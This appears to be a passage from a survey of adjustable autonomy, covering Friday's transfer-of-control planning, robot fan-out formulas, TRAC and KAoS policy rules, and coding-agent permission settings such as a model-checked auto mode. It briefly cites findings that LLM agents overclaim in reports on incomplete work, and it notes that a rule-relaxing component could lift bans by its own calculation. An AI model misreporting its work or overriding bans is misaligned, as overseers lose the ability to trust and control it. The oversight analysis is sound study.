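With an exponential wait cost, the agent should eventually stop waiting, unless a deadline stops the cost from rising. But if the wait cost rises by the same amount every minute and the reply rate is constant, the case for waiting is the same after a hundred minutes as after one. An agent that was right to ask should then keep waiting indefinitely, however large the total wait cost becomes, because only the cost still to come affects the decision.

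Under the second lemma, a D action is worth including if it reduces the expected wait cost by more than the action's own cost. The researchers found that D actions help most when the chance of a reply is neither very high nor very low. The table shows this for a 30-minute postponement at the start of the meeting, with a gap of 40 and the same illustrative wait cost. Each figure is the highest cost at which the agent should still postpone, and includes the benefit of making the person more likely to decide.

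| Average time to reply | Value of a 30-minute postponement |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.9 |
| 1 hour | 12.6 |
| 2 days | 0.05 |

Someone who usually answers in five minutes will probably answer in time without the postponement, and someone who takes two days will almost certainly miss the deadline even with it. For someone who takes an hour, the postponement raises the chance of an answer in time from 27% to 56%.

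Under the third lemma, no number of D actions is always best, because any number can be optimal for some combination of wait cost, reply rate and decision quality. A third postponement may annoy people more than the first. Each postponement also moves the team to a flatter part of an exponential curve, so the next one saves less.

Together, the lemmas show that no single strategy is best in every situation and that a longer strategy is not necessarily better. A designer can also use them to rule out whole families of strategies before searching for the best one. This helps because the number of possible strategies grows quickly. With three possible decision-makers, there are 729 ways to order six transfers of control, even without any postponements.

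### How Friday chose a strategy

The formula assumes that the user stays in one place. If someone left their desk with a question on the screen, their expected reply time would jump from five minutes to an hour. Friday therefore used a Markov decision process, a standard way to plan a series of actions whose results are uncertain.

A Markov decision process describes the world as a set of states. For Friday, a state included who had control, the user's location, any reply from the user, the time relative to the meeting and whether the meeting had already been moved. In each of the roughly 2,800 states for a meeting, Friday could ask the user, wait, postpone the meeting by various amounts, cancel it, or tell the others whether the user was coming. The designers specified how likely each action was to lead to each possible next state. If Friday asked and waited, for example, the user might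 answer, say nothing or set off for the meeting room.

Each step also brought a reward or a penalty. Friday earned a reward if the meeting took place, and more if its user attended. It was penalized for keeping people waiting, moving the meeting or interrupting the user. A message to a mobile phone counted as a bigger interruption than a window on the office computer.

Value iteration, a standard algorithm, then calculated the value of each state, including what was likely to follow from it, and found the best action for each. Researchers call the result a policy, which here does not mean a rule set by a person. In one example, written HD in the letter notation, Friday asked the user, waited as the situation changed, and then postponed the meeting by 15 minutes on its own authority.

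Waiting without asking could also be the best action. Ten minutes before a meeting, users know better than they did two hours before whether they will be late, so an early question might only get a guess. But Friday's planner assumed that every reply was correct. If a user asked for a 15-minute postponement, the planner assumed they would arrive on time for the new start.

### Letting users forbid or require actions

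Users often knew things about themselves that the designers did not. For example, someone might always answer questions when in the office at the start of a meeting, but few people could express that as a probability for Friday to use. Friday might have learned the pattern eventually, but only by making many decisions without it.

Scerri and colleagues gave users a tool for writing constraints. A user could forbid Friday from taking an action in certain situations, or forbid the situations themselves, such as a meeting at noon. A user who always answered in the office could forbid every action there except asking. Users could also require an action or a situation, and Friday then had to choose a plan that guaranteed it would eventually happen.

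If a user's constraints banned every action Friday could take in some situation, Friday also had to avoid any earlier action that might lead there. When a ban conflicted with a requirement, Friday followed the ban, though a designer could reverse that order. Both took priority over expected utility, so Friday could not break a ban to get a better expected result.

The researchers proved that an agent following the resulting plan would break a ban with probability zero, as long as there was a plan that avoided breaking one. The proof covers only the events in the Markov decision process and assumes that Friday knows which state it is in. If the infrared signals showed a user in the wrong room, Friday could still do something the user had forbidden.

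To measure the constraints' effect, the researchers merged those of all the users into a set of ten. In a version of the meeting problem with 2,760 states, the ten constraints ruled out 1,180 states and cut the average number of permitted actions in the rest from 3.3 to 2.5. They also reduced planning time by 28%, and by 53% in the largest version of the problem. No individual user was willing or able to write ten constraints, and even all ten left Friday with many strategies to choose from.

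### Tests of the model

The researchers used the formula to compare four simple strategies for two kinds of meeting and three user locations. They then checked which strategy Friday's planner chose in each case.

| Meeting and user's location | A | H | HA | HDA | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, active participant, in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 | DDHDA |
| The same, away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 | DDHA |
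| The same, at the meeting place | 14.8 | −200,000 | 39.2 | 39.1 | HA |
| Large meeting, passive participant, in the office | 14.6 | −7 trillion | 30.74 | 30.65 | DDHA |
| The same, away from the department | 14.6 | −200 quadrillion | 14.6 | 7.7 | DDHA |
| The same, at the meeting place | 14.5 | −700 trillion | 25.1 | 23.5 | HA |

The enormous losses under H come from the exponential wait cost. If the cost grows faster than the chance of continued silence shrinks, a few very long waits dominate the average, and only the deadline keeps the total finite. A real meeting can't go that badly, since people would give up and go back to work. The first lemma also shows that waiting indefinitely could be right if the cost rises steadily. The case against H therefore depends on long delays becoming disproportionately worse, which is plausible for people waiting in a meeting but not for every decision.

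The figures support D much less strongly. HDA beats HA in only one row, by 0.15. Yet in four of the six cases, the planner postponed the meeting twice before asking the user. The researchers explain that it did this to reduce its uncertainty about the user, which the formula does not include. If we ignore those opening postponements, the planner's choices fit the formula closely. This mainly shows that the two are consistent, because the team built the planner from the same model.

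The model also predicts that one fixed strategy is enough when reply rates and costs hardly vary, as in the auctions to choose a speaker. The team replaced the auction planner with three lines of code for HA and replayed the logs of three auctions. The original planner had closed bidding with 25%, 14% and 29% of the time remaining, and the short program closed it with 26%, 20% and 23% remaining. In a four-day auction, the two would therefore differ by about six hours at most.

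To see whether longer strategies were useful outside the office, the researchers generated random teams of 3 to 25 decision-makers. Each had a random reply rate and a random decision quality, and one agent could always answer instantly but made the worst decisions. The optimal strategy transferred control more than once in 70% of cases.

When the wait cost rose very slowly, it was usually best to hand the decision to the best decision-maker and wait. When it rose fast, it was usually best for the agent to give that person a brief chance to decide and then take over. Longer strategies were most useful when the wait cost rose at a rate between these extremes, though they usually had fewer than eight steps. The 70% figure depends on how the researchers generated the teams and is not an estimate for real workplaces.

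Another experiment varied the penalties in Friday's planner and counted the states in which it would ask the user. It asked most when the penalties were moderate. If the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting is low, Friday's mistakes do little harm and it can decide alone. If the penalty is very high, Friday decides alone even when it is likely to be wrong, because an unanswered question would do too much harm. The same happened with the penalty for moving a meeting. When it was low, Friday could move the meeting because a mistake would do little harm, and when it was high, leaving the meeting where it was was clearly the better choice.

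These results show that raising the penalty for a bad outcome can make an agent consult people less. The experiment counted every state equally, including those that rarely occur, so the results do not show how often users would get a question.

Friday's settings were in ranges where small changes had little effect on its choices. Outside those ranges, a small change could alter its choices a lot, especially a change in how much a meeting was worth without the user. A team that reused the planner for another job would need to check again how sensitive its choices were to the settings.

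### LookOut and the robots in the same terms

Scerri and colleagues also applied the model to two earlier systems. In their terms, LookOut follows A when it drafts an appointment or stays silent, and H when it asks. When the wait cost is zero, their model gives the same choice between these strategies as Horvitz's. A higher wait cost can change the best choice, so they concluded that Horvitz's method would need to be modified for many team tasks.

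They wrote that LookOut does not deal with the possibility of no timely response. That is slightly unfair, since LookOut's animated character apologised and left if nobody answered. This was in effect an HA strategy in which the final A always meant doing nothing. LookOut could safely do nothing because nobody else was waiting for the draft appointment.

The other system was a group of remotely operated robots, for which Goodrich and colleagues had measured how performance fell as the operator paid less attention. The modelers represented direct steering as H, full autonomy as A, and the arrangements in between with lower wait costs or a D action. The model's curves had the same general shape as the measured ones. But the modelers drew theirs after the experiment and chose the decision qualities themselves, so the match shows that the model can describe such robots, not that it could have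 predicted the results.

### Several questions for one person

The formula treats each decision in isolation. Scerri and colleagues pointed out that when an agent hands a user many decisions at once, the user is less likely to answer any of them promptly. Suppose the person who normally answers in 5 minutes now has several questions waiting and takes 20 minutes on average. With a gap of 4, the agent should take control back after about 7 minutes instead of 21. If each agent sets its time limit without knowing about the others' questions, all of them will wait too long.

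Agents can also affect one another's decisions. If one person's Friday is about to postpone a meeting, the other Fridays don't need to ask their users whether they will be late. The researchers left these interactions for future work because including them would make the planning much more complex. They also left out strategies that ask several people at once and arrangements in which a person contributes to a decision without taking it over completely.

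Another omission was reversible decisions. If the user could undo an agent's decision later, the agent's mistakes would be less harmful. If this reduced the gap in the original example from 4 to 1, the agent should again wait only 7 minutes. Whether this helps depends on how completely the user can undo the decision.

Assuming a constant reply rate is a more basic weakness. The researchers considered it a reasonable approximation for people moving around an office, but an agent rarely knows which rate applies. Suppose the user is equally likely to be at their desk, where replies average five minutes, or away from it, where they average an hour. After 15 minutes of silence, the chance that they are at the desk is only 6%. An agent that takes this into account should give up after about 7½ minutes when the gap is 4, compared with 21 minutes if it knew the user was at their desk. Friday's location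 tracking therefore also helped it decide how long to wait.

Later projects applied the strategies to larger teams. *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination* (Scerri, Sycara and Tambe, 2004) reports initial results from an approach intended to let a few people oversee many uncrewed aircraft. The researchers made each coordination problem a separate task so that the software could identify the ones for which human input might be useful. A mobile agent, a program that moves from one computer to another, then carried the decision around the group. It followed a transfer-of-control strategy to find someone who could decide, or decided by itself, so a slow reply would not hold up the aircraft.

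In *The Future of Disaster Response*, Schurr, Marecki and colleagues extended the idea to strategies for a whole team with a system called DEFACTO. Unlike separate strategies for each agent, a team strategy can account for how many agents need the same person's attention.

### When the person is wrong

Friday's planner assumed that users' replies were correct. That was reasonable when the question was whether someone would be late, because the user usually knew more than Friday did. In a disaster, a person directing many agents may know less about each place than the agent there does.

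In *RIAACT*, Schurr, Marecki and Tambe (2008) addressed the inconsistent decisions that can result when people and agents have very different views of the world. Human advice had sometimes made a team perform worse, so the agents could neither always accept it nor always reject it. Suppose a commander tells a fire crew's agent to take a road that the agent knows is blocked. The agent could obey and lose time, refuse and risk ignoring something only the commander knows, or take a minute to point out the blockage.

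The general model can represent a person who decides worse than the agent. The gap is then negative, and the agent should not ask. But this helps only if the agent knows before asking that the person would decide worse. In the fire crew's case, the disagreement appears after the commander has replied, so the agent must decide whether resolving it is worth the delay. RIAACT was designed for teams that face deadlines and can't be sure how long a person's actions will take, so even a short discussion is risky for them.

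### Competence-aware systems

Friday and the RIAACT agents both needed information about how good their decisions were compared with a person's. Friday's designers supplied much of that information in advance. Shlomo Zilberstein's group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst later developed competence-aware systems, which learn from people's reactions how much independence suits each situation.

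*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020) describes a system with four levels of autonomy. With no autonomy, a person does the job. With verified autonomy, the machine needs approval before it acts. With supervised autonomy, it acts while a person watches and can step in, and with unsupervised autonomy, it acts alone. The machine predicts how likely it is to receive approval, disapproval, an override or no feedback, then looks for the plan that reaches its goal at the lowest expected cost, including the cost of people's help.

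Suppose a delivery robot reaches a heavy door and can either ask for approval or go ahead while someone watches. In this illustrative example, asking carries a penalty of 2, plus 6 for a detour if the person refuses. Going ahead under supervision carries a penalty of 1, plus 10 if the person overrides the robot halfway through the door. If the chance that the person objects is 5%, the average penalty is 2.3 for asking and 1.5 for going ahead, so the robot should go ahead. If the chance is 40%, the averages are 4.4 and 5, so it should ask. The two options are equally good at 25%.

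In *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020), every state and action in the plan includes a level of autonomy, so the robot can change levels during its journey. It might cross an empty corridor alone and ask for approval at the next door. This provides a method for deciding when a running system should change levels, which Sheridan and Verplank's scale lacked. An "autonomy profile" lists the levels allowed for each action in each situation, and the plan may use only those. Like the bans that Friday's users wrote, the profile takes priority over any calculation of cost.

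A competence-aware system still needs an accurate estimate of how people will react, just as language-model agents need accurate probabilities to choose between asking and acting. Silence is especially hard to interpret, because a supervisor who watched the robot go through the door and was satisfied may say nothing, and so will one who had left the room. If the robot counts both as acceptance, unwatched trips will raise its confidence as much as trips the supervisor watched and approved.

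## One operator and several robots

A person who runs several robots leaves most of them unattended at any moment. Researchers at Brigham Young University studied how long a robot can go without attention, and therefore how many robots one person can manage. Their paper *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy* (Goodrich, Olsen and colleagues, 2001) compares control methods by how fast a robot's performance falls when the operator turns to something else.

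### Four ways to control a robot

The prototype consisted of two small wheeled robots and a laptop. The operator chose how much each robot did by itself:

- **Direct driving:** The operator steers with a joystick and the robot adjusts the steering to avoid obstacles, though it gives way if the operator persists.
- **Waypoints:** The operator marks points on a map and the robot finds its way from one to the next.
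- **Regions of interest:** The operator marks areas to visit or avoid, and the robot takes them into account as it explores. In 2001 this was still an early design.
- **Full autonomy:** The robot wanders about and maps its surroundings without any human input.

Crandall and Goodrich, in a companion paper with the same title, explain how one navigation program can serve several of these modes. The program starts with a proposed direction from the joystick or from symbols on the map. In full autonomy, the proposed direction is always straight ahead. Seven sonar sensors facing roughly that way then vote. A sensor votes for its own direction if the nearest obstacle is more than 65 inches away, and against it if the obstacle is within 40 inches. The program combines the votes into a heading and rejects that heading if it would soon take the robot out of the area the sonar shows to be clear.

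For each mode, Goodrich and colleagues drew a curve of the robot's effectiveness against the time since the operator last attended to it. Direct driving starts highest but falls almost vertically. Full autonomy gives a low, flat line, and the other two modes lie in between.

The curves differ because detailed instructions let a robot do more but run out sooner. A joystick command is useful for a moment, while a list of waypoints lasts until the robot reaches the last one. A fully autonomous robot needs no instructions, so neglect doesn't affect it, but it can do only what its programmers have prepared it for. Goodrich and colleagues compared neglect to the signal delay in controlling a distant spacecraft. When an operator turns from one robot to another, the first has to wait for its next command as if it had moved further away.

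Goodrich and colleagues drew these curves by reasoning about each mode, and their 2001 paper reports no measurements of neglect. It mentions only preliminary experiments, in which the joystick mode seemed easy to use. They were still planning their first experiment on neglect, in which people would drive a robot around one floor of a building while counting down from 3,653 by sevens. Scerri and colleagues later treated the curves as experimental results when they compared them with their own model of waiting, but the resemblance between the two sets of curves shows only that two theories agree.

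### Measuring the effect of neglect

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) reported the measurements. Forty students guided simulated robots through mazes towards a goal. The researchers measured performance as a robot's progress along the shortest route, divided by the distance it could have covered at top speed. A robot driving straight to its goal scored 100%, and one going the wrong way scored below zero.

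The students drove the robot directly, used "point-to-point" control to tell it what to do at the next junction, or used "scripted" control to give it a series of waypoints. When they had finished with a robot, the computer blocked their access to it for up to a minute while they guided a second robot or did two-digit sums.

In moderately complex mazes, a scripted robot still performed at about 40% of capacity after 30 seconds of neglect. Robots under the other two schemes had fallen to or near zero. A directly driven robot recovered fastest when its operator returned, but it needed nearly constant attention to average even 30%.

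The team also tested one real robot in a condemned building, with eight students who had driven it before and who played Tetris when they were not attending to it. Point-to-point control reached a higher peak than scripted control, but its performance fell faster, much as the 2001 curves suggested. Scripted control had been the better choice overall in the simulator, but the real robot's estimate of its position was often wrong, so it could misplace the waypoints. How much peak performance an operator gives up for more autonomy therefore depends on how well the robot carries out its instructions.

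### The fan-out formula

Neglect tolerance is how long a robot performs acceptably without its operator's attention. (Crandall and colleagues call this "neglect time".) Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to bring it back up to standard, including the time to work out what it has been doing. Fan-out is the number of robots one person can manage. For identical robots doing independent jobs, the formula is:

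fan-out = neglect tolerance / interaction time + 1

Suppose each robot can run alone for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention. While the first robot runs, the operator can attend to three others for 20 seconds each and return to the first just as its 60 seconds end. The fan-out is 60/20 + 1 = 4.

Each robot takes up 20 seconds of an 80-second cycle, or a quarter of the operator's time, so four robots leave the operator no time for anything else. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich call this kind of per-robot measure "robot attention demand".

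When the robots differ, adding up these shares isn't enough to show whether one operator can manage them all. Suppose one robot can run unattended for 10 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, while another can run for 60 and needs 20. Together they take up only 75% of the operator's time. But whenever the operator spends 20 seconds on the second robot, the first will be left unattended for more than 10, unless the operator can break off halfway through.

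The result also depends on the performance a designer is willing to accept. A lower standard lets the operator leave each robot alone for longer, but the robot may then take longer to correct. *Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance* (Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich, 2003) found that, in simulated exploration tasks, a robot's performance peaked at a certain share of the operator's time and declined when the robot received more.

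They also used measurements from single robots to predict how quickly one person could collect nine targets with three robots. The predictions were close in simple mazes. In complex ones, people controlling robots junction by junction finished much sooner than predicted. They had stationed the robots in different parts of the maze, waited for a target to appear near one of them, and ignored the rest. The formula assumes that every robot has its own job, but these operators could choose which robot to use. The method still ranked the different combinations of control schemes mostly correctly, which is often what a designer needs to know.

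### Counting the robots that are working

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tried to measure directly how many robots one operator can control. They first estimated neglect tolerance by giving a simulated robot a random goal and timing how long it made progress. The estimates were consistently too high because people redirected robots early when they saw a dead end ahead, and gave robots short, safe goals when they did not trust them with longer ones. An operator's confidence in a robot can therefore limit its neglect tolerance as much as the robot's abilities do.

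Olsen and Wood switched to "activity time", which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. They defined fan-out as activity time divided by interaction time. This gives the same result as the earlier formula if the robot keeps working while the operator attends to it. If the robot stands still during that time, fan-out in the example is 60/20 = 3. The operator still manages four robots, but on average only three are working.

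To measure fan-out, the researchers gave each person 18 simulated robots to search a maze for ten targets, and counted how many robots were active on average. Students who were paid only for their time often made little effort, so the researchers held races for groups of eight, with cash prizes. The robots came in three types. "Simple" robots stopped at any obstacle, "bounce" robots tried to get around it, and "plan" robots worked out a route past the obstacles within range of their sensors.

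| Robot type | Active robots, 35% obstacles | Active robots, 22% obstacles | Active robots, 35% obstacles and a smaller display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Bounce | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Plan | 5.1 | 9.1 | 4.0 |

The smaller display made people scroll to see the whole maze, and this alone lowered the fan-out of the most capable robots by about a fifth. A figure such as "nine robots per operator" therefore applies to one combination of robot, task and screen.

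These figures show how many robots people kept moving, which may differ from the number that would finish the search fastest. To find that number, Olsen and Wood would have had to repeat the task with many team sizes, which they considered too expensive. They also couldn't measure interaction time directly, because much of it is spent thinking, so they calculated it from the other two quantities and checked whether it stayed the same for different robots with the same interface. The calculated time did stay the same in the first two sets of races, but not on the smaller display.

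In another set of races, the researchers made the bounce robots slower, so that they could run for longer between commands. The average number of active robots rose from 1.6 at the highest speed to 4.4 at the lowest, and the calculated interaction time rose by about 40%. Olsen and Wood thought interaction time rose because people with more robots spend more time checking which one needs help and remembering what it was doing. The formula treats interaction time as fixed, so it will tend to overestimate how many robots someone can manage.

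### Queues and lost awareness

Robots rarely need help one after another at convenient intervals. If two get stuck at once, one has to wait while the operator deals with the other. The operator may also fail to notice that a robot is stuck. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added both kinds of waiting to the formula (UAVs are uncrewed aircraft):

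fan-out = neglect tolerance / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If the robots in the example wait an average of 10 seconds for their turn, the fan-out falls from 4 to 60/30 + 1 = 3. If each also waits 30 seconds before the operator notices it, the fan-out is 60/60 + 1 = 2.

The researchers tested the correction with 12 people, each supervising four simulated aircraft on a bombing mission. Most were military officers or trainees, and none had operated such aircraft in service. The aircraft flew themselves, but the operators had to change the plan when something unexpected happened, 7 times in an easy half-hour session and 13 times in a hard one. Each person worked with one of four kinds of support:

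- **Manual:** a table of each aircraft's schedule
- **Passive:** the same information as a colour-coded timeline
- **Active:** the timeline, with warnings of busy periods and suggestions for avoiding them
- **Superactive:** the timeline, with software that armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds

The waiting time lowered the estimated fan-out by 36% with the superactive support and by up to 67% with the other kinds. Lost awareness accounted for 63% of the waiting in the easy sessions and 72% in the hard ones. Automating the weapons left people with less to do, but they still missed other problems, such as an aircraft flying into a danger zone.

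In the hard sessions, people with the active support unexpectedly left aircraft waiting in queues for longer than people with the passive or superactive support did. The active support's suggestions could fix one busy period and create another, and people became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the aircraft. An assistant that helps an operator plan can therefore reduce the number of robots the operator can manage.

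Only three people used each kind of support, so the differences between the kinds are uncertain. Cummings and Mitchell also counted time as lost awareness whenever an aircraft had a problem and its operator was doing nothing. This could include time the operator spent thinking about a problem they had already noticed. The percentages are therefore rough estimates, but the main point does not depend on them, because any waiting lowers the fan-out.

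Cummings and Mitchell regard even the corrected figure as an upper limit. They cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the original example, two robots would keep the operator busy 50% of the time, three 75% and four 100%. By that standard, only two robots are comfortably manageable, even if the operator notices every problem. Waiting times measured with four aircraft may also underestimate those for eight, because longer queues can form.

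### Robots that ask for help

An operator is less likely to overlook a stuck robot if the robot can signal for help. The 2001 prototype had a simple list of robots that needed attention, and its designers planned to extend the list to robots that had finished their tasks or might be stuck. They also envisioned software that would give a robot more autonomy when its operator had too much to do.

Fong, Thorpe and Baur developed a more active approach, collaborative control, for remotely driven robots. As Scerri and colleagues describe it, the robot uses the person as a resource for perception and reasoning that it can't do well enough itself. For example, a robot that detects something green in its path might send the operator a picture and ask whether it is grass that the robot can drive through. The operator answers, and the robot continues driving.

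A short question could raise the fan-out considerably. If an answer takes 5 seconds and the robot can then run for 60, the formula gives 60/5 + 1 = 13 robots. But the operator first has to remember where the robot is and what it is trying to do. If that takes another 10 seconds, the fan-out is only 5. Cummings and Mitchell could not measure the time spent on this reorientation separately from the rest of the interaction.

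Asking also works only if the robot recognises that it has a problem. A robot that mistakes a bush for grass will drive into it without asking. Scerri and colleagues noted that the work on collaborative control had not yet dealt with unavailable operators. A transfer-of-control strategy could handle this case by having the robot wait for a limited time and then take a longer but safer route.

Sometimes the operator has to do part of the job. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University applied sliding autonomy to robotic assembly, so that a person could take over parts of the task and leave the rest to the robots. Even rare takeovers can use up a lot of an operator's time. If four out of five calls for help take 20 seconds but the fifth requires two minutes of manual work, the average interaction time is 40 seconds, and the fan-out in the original example falls from 4 to 2.5. During those two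 minutes, every other robot that needs help has to wait. If the robots are assembling one structure, some may also have to wait for the part that the person is fitting.

### Several language-model agents

The same arithmetic applies to a programmer who runs several coding agents. If each agent works alone for 12 minutes, and the programmer needs 4 minutes to read the result and give the next instruction, the formula gives 12/4 + 1 = 4 agents. If the programmer checks the result carefully and needs 12 minutes, the formula gives only 2. An agent that stops every minute for permission has a neglect tolerance of one minute, however capable it is.

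Neglect tolerance is hard to measure for a coding agent. In Olsen and Wood's simulation, a moving robot was always getting closer to its goal, so the researchers could tell when it stopped being useful. A coding agent that misunderstands its instructions in the second minute may go on producing plausible code for the other ten. Counting all 12 minutes as useful work would overestimate the fan-out. The agent's report may not reveal the problem either, since *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* found that reports on incomplete work could mislead the reader.

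A programmer can shorten the checks by relying on automatic tests, but will then not notice errors that the tests miss. This is the lost awareness that Cummings and Mitchell added to the formula. The agents also need to work on separate things. If two of them edit the same program, one can break what the other has just finished, and the programmer has to understand both changes to repair it.

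## Rules set in advance: TRAC, KAoS and permissions in coding agents

A programmer can keep a coding agent from stopping often to ask questions by giving it instructions in advance, such as "run the tests without asking, but ask before deleting anything". Such an instruction is a policy rule, which permits, forbids or requires an action. It stays in force while the person is busy elsewhere, and they can change it while the agent runs. Friday's users could also write such rules, but only as limits on a planner that weighed the drawbacks of its options. In the early 2000s, two American groups made rules the main means of control.

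### TRAC: permission, consultation and preference

Karen Myers and David Morley worked at SRI International, a research institute in California, on a framework called Taskable Reactive Agent Communities (TRAC). Myers and Morley (2001), in *Directing Agent Communities*, describe a prototype in which one supervisor directs simulated trucks and helicopters after a hurricane in Central America. Each vehicle has its own software agent, which surveys roads, finds out what towns need and responds to emergencies. The agents can do all of this without help, and TRAC lets them do so unless a rule restricts them. The supervisor can write three kinds of rule:

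- **Permission requirements** name actions that need her approval, such as abandoning a survey with a priority above 3.
- **Consultation requirements** name choices the agent must leave to her, such as where to put a staging base.
- **Strategy preferences** tell the agent which methods to favour, such as using helicopters for surveys only where trucks can't get through for more than a week.

A permission requirement gives the supervisor a veto, and a consultation requirement gives her the decision. A preference doesn't transfer control, because the agent still chooses by itself.

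For software to apply a rule, it has to recognise the actions the rule covers. TRAC's designers therefore labelled each of an agent's plans with features such as "abandon", "postpone" or "adopt". One of their example rules, in plain form, has two parts:

- **When it applies:** the agent is working on a survey request from the operations manager.
- **What needs permission:** any plan labelled "abandon", if the task it would abandon is a survey.

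Suppose a truck is surveying a bridge for the operations manager when a medical emergency occurs nearby. The truck's agent ranks its possible plans as usual and puts abandoning the survey first. Before acting, it compares that plan with the rule, finds a match and asks the supervisor. If she refuses, it checks the next plan in its ranking, and continues until it finds one it may carry out or has none left.

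The next plan might be to postpone the survey. That plan has a different label, so the truck drives off without asking again. If the supervisor refused because she needed to know about the bridge at once, she should have written a rule about postponing as well.

Myers and Morley set no time limit for her answer, so a permission requirement works like the strategy H, in which the agent asks and waits. A carefully written rule can avoid some of the waiting. In another of their examples, agents must consult about staging bases only when they are in radio contact, so an agent out of contact is free to choose. An agent in contact may still be left waiting if no one is listening.

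### When rules conflict

Preferences can contradict one another, unlike permission and consultation requirements, which only add questions for the agent to ask. If an agent discarded every plan that broke a preference, two opposed preferences could leave it with no plan. Myers and Morley (2002), in *Resolving Conflicts in Agent Guidance*, instead give each preference a weight. A plan's score is the total weight of the preferences it satisfies minus the total weight of those it violates, and the agent chooses the plan with the highest score.

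A preference can also conflict with the situation. Myers and Morley give the example of a rule to adopt medical emergencies that involve more than five people. If every vehicle is busy, no agent can respond at once, although the supervisor plainly wanted somebody to go. Myers and Morley write that both plans for adopting a task need a free vehicle, but by their own definitions, a busy agent could adopt the emergency, and so satisfy the rule, by adding it to its queue.

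They let the agent build a longer plan that first frees the vehicle by pausing or ending its current task. The table scores the options under two preferences with illustrative weights: respond immediately to emergencies involving more than five people (weight 5), and do not abandon surveys (weight 3).

| Plan | Emergency rule | Survey rule | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the survey and respond | +5 | +3 | 8 |
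| Abandon the survey and respond | +5 | −3 | 2 |
| Finish the survey, then respond | −5 | +3 | −2 |
| Ignore the emergency | −5 | +3 | −2 |

The agent pauses the survey, which is sensible. But the last two plans get the same score because the method measures only whether a plan breaks a rule, not how badly, so help that arrives an hour late scores no better than no help.

Interrupting a task may also require clean-up. A truck that has collected supplies may have to drop them at a depot for another vehicle to deliver. Myers and Morley wrote these clean-up steps by hand, which was practical because each task had fewer than five parts. The prototype interrupts a task only if the task isn't nearly finished, the new one has at least equal priority, and some preference favors the change. Myers and Morley considered having the system ask the supervisor about each conflict but thought this could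 burden her with too many decisions. They planned to let her write further rules for the common cases and have the system ask her about the rest.

The software detects only direct contradictions, so it would miss a conflict between two plans that each obey the rules but later need the same road. Rules for the whole group, such as keeping two trucks within 15 miles of headquarters, were also left for future work. The papers explain how agents can follow rules, but neither reports a trial in which supervisors wrote them, so they don't show whether people would write good ones.

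### KAoS: what an agent can, may and must do

In TRAC, each agent checks the rules as part of its own decision-making, so its developers have to build in those checks. KAoS, a system from Jeffrey Bradshaw's group at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, applies rules from outside the agent. In *An Ontology-Based Representation for Policy-Governed Adjustable Autonomy*, Jung, Bradshaw and colleagues present policy rules as a way to regulate software without changing its code or needing its cooperation. This is useful when agents come from several developers or when an agent is faulty.

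KAoS has two types of rule. An authorisation permits or forbids an action, and an obligation requires an action or waives a requirement. Separate programs called guards enforce these rules. Suppose a hospital delivery robot's software plans a route through an operating theatre. A guard that checks each movement command against the rules can block the command to enter, even though the robot's software contains no rule against entering.

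Bradshaw's group also distinguished between what an agent can do, what it may do and what it must do. The delivery robot can enter the medicine store if it has a key, may enter if it is authorised to, and must enter if it is obliged to restock the shelves. Ball and Callaghan (2012), in *Explorations of Autonomy*, summarise the resulting method as adjusting an agent's permissions, its obligations, the actions open to it (for instance by limiting its resources), and its capabilities.

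A supervisor can therefore keep the robot out by forbidding it to enter or by taking away its key. A ban is easier to lift in an emergency, but it works only if the guard sees every command that could open the door, whereas taking away the key works even if the guard misses one. Obligations are the hardest rules to enforce from outside, because a guard can block a message but can't make a robot with a flat battery send one.

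Fixed rules may no longer suit a situation that has changed, and the person who wrote them may be too busy to notice. Bradshaw's group designed a component called Kaa, short for "KAoS adjustable autonomy", to adjust an agent's autonomy in such cases. *Kaa* (Bradshaw, Jung and colleagues, 2005) describes how the component uses influence diagrams, which link possible decisions to uncertain events and their value, to work out whether an adjustment would improve the expected result. The component might, for example, let a robot proceed without approval when its operator has stopped answering. James Allen, who had classified mixed-initiative dialogue in 1999, was a co-author of the paper.

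The group built a working version of Kaa and demonstrated it in research on clearing naval mines with robots. This showed that the mechanism can run, but it is little evidence that Kaa would change rules when a supervisor would want it to. Kaa also needs the same kinds of probabilities and utilities as LookOut. A component that can relax rules needs rules of its own, because otherwise Kaa could lift a ban whenever it calculated that breaking it would be better.

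### Permission settings in coding agents

Policy rules came into everyday use with coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the settings of the company's agent, Claude Code, which originally asked for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Its users mostly write rules to remove these requests, whereas a supervisor in TRAC wrote rules to add them, because TRAC's agents were free to act until she restricted them.

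| Setting | What happens when the agent wants to run a command |
|---|---|
| Approval prompt | The agent waits for the user to approve or refuse |
| Allow rule | The command runs without a prompt if it fits a pattern the user has approved |
| Deny rule | The software blocks the command |
| Sandbox | The command runs in an isolated area and can't reach much outside it |
| Bypass | Every command runs without a prompt |
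| Auto mode | A second language model checks the command and lets it run or blocks it |

In Bradshaw's terms, the sandbox limits what the agent can do, while the other settings concern what it may do. Other developers combine the same elements differently. According to the blog post *Why Anthropic added auto mode to Claude Code* (2026), OpenAI's Codex has separate settings for the sandbox and the approval prompts, and Cline lets users approve whole categories of action.

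An allow rule can permit far more than its author intended. A rule that lets an agent run any Python program looks similar to a narrow rule that lets it run a code formatter, but a Python program can delete files, send data over the internet or start other programs. Auto mode therefore sets aside the broad allow rules it recognises and keeps the narrow ones.

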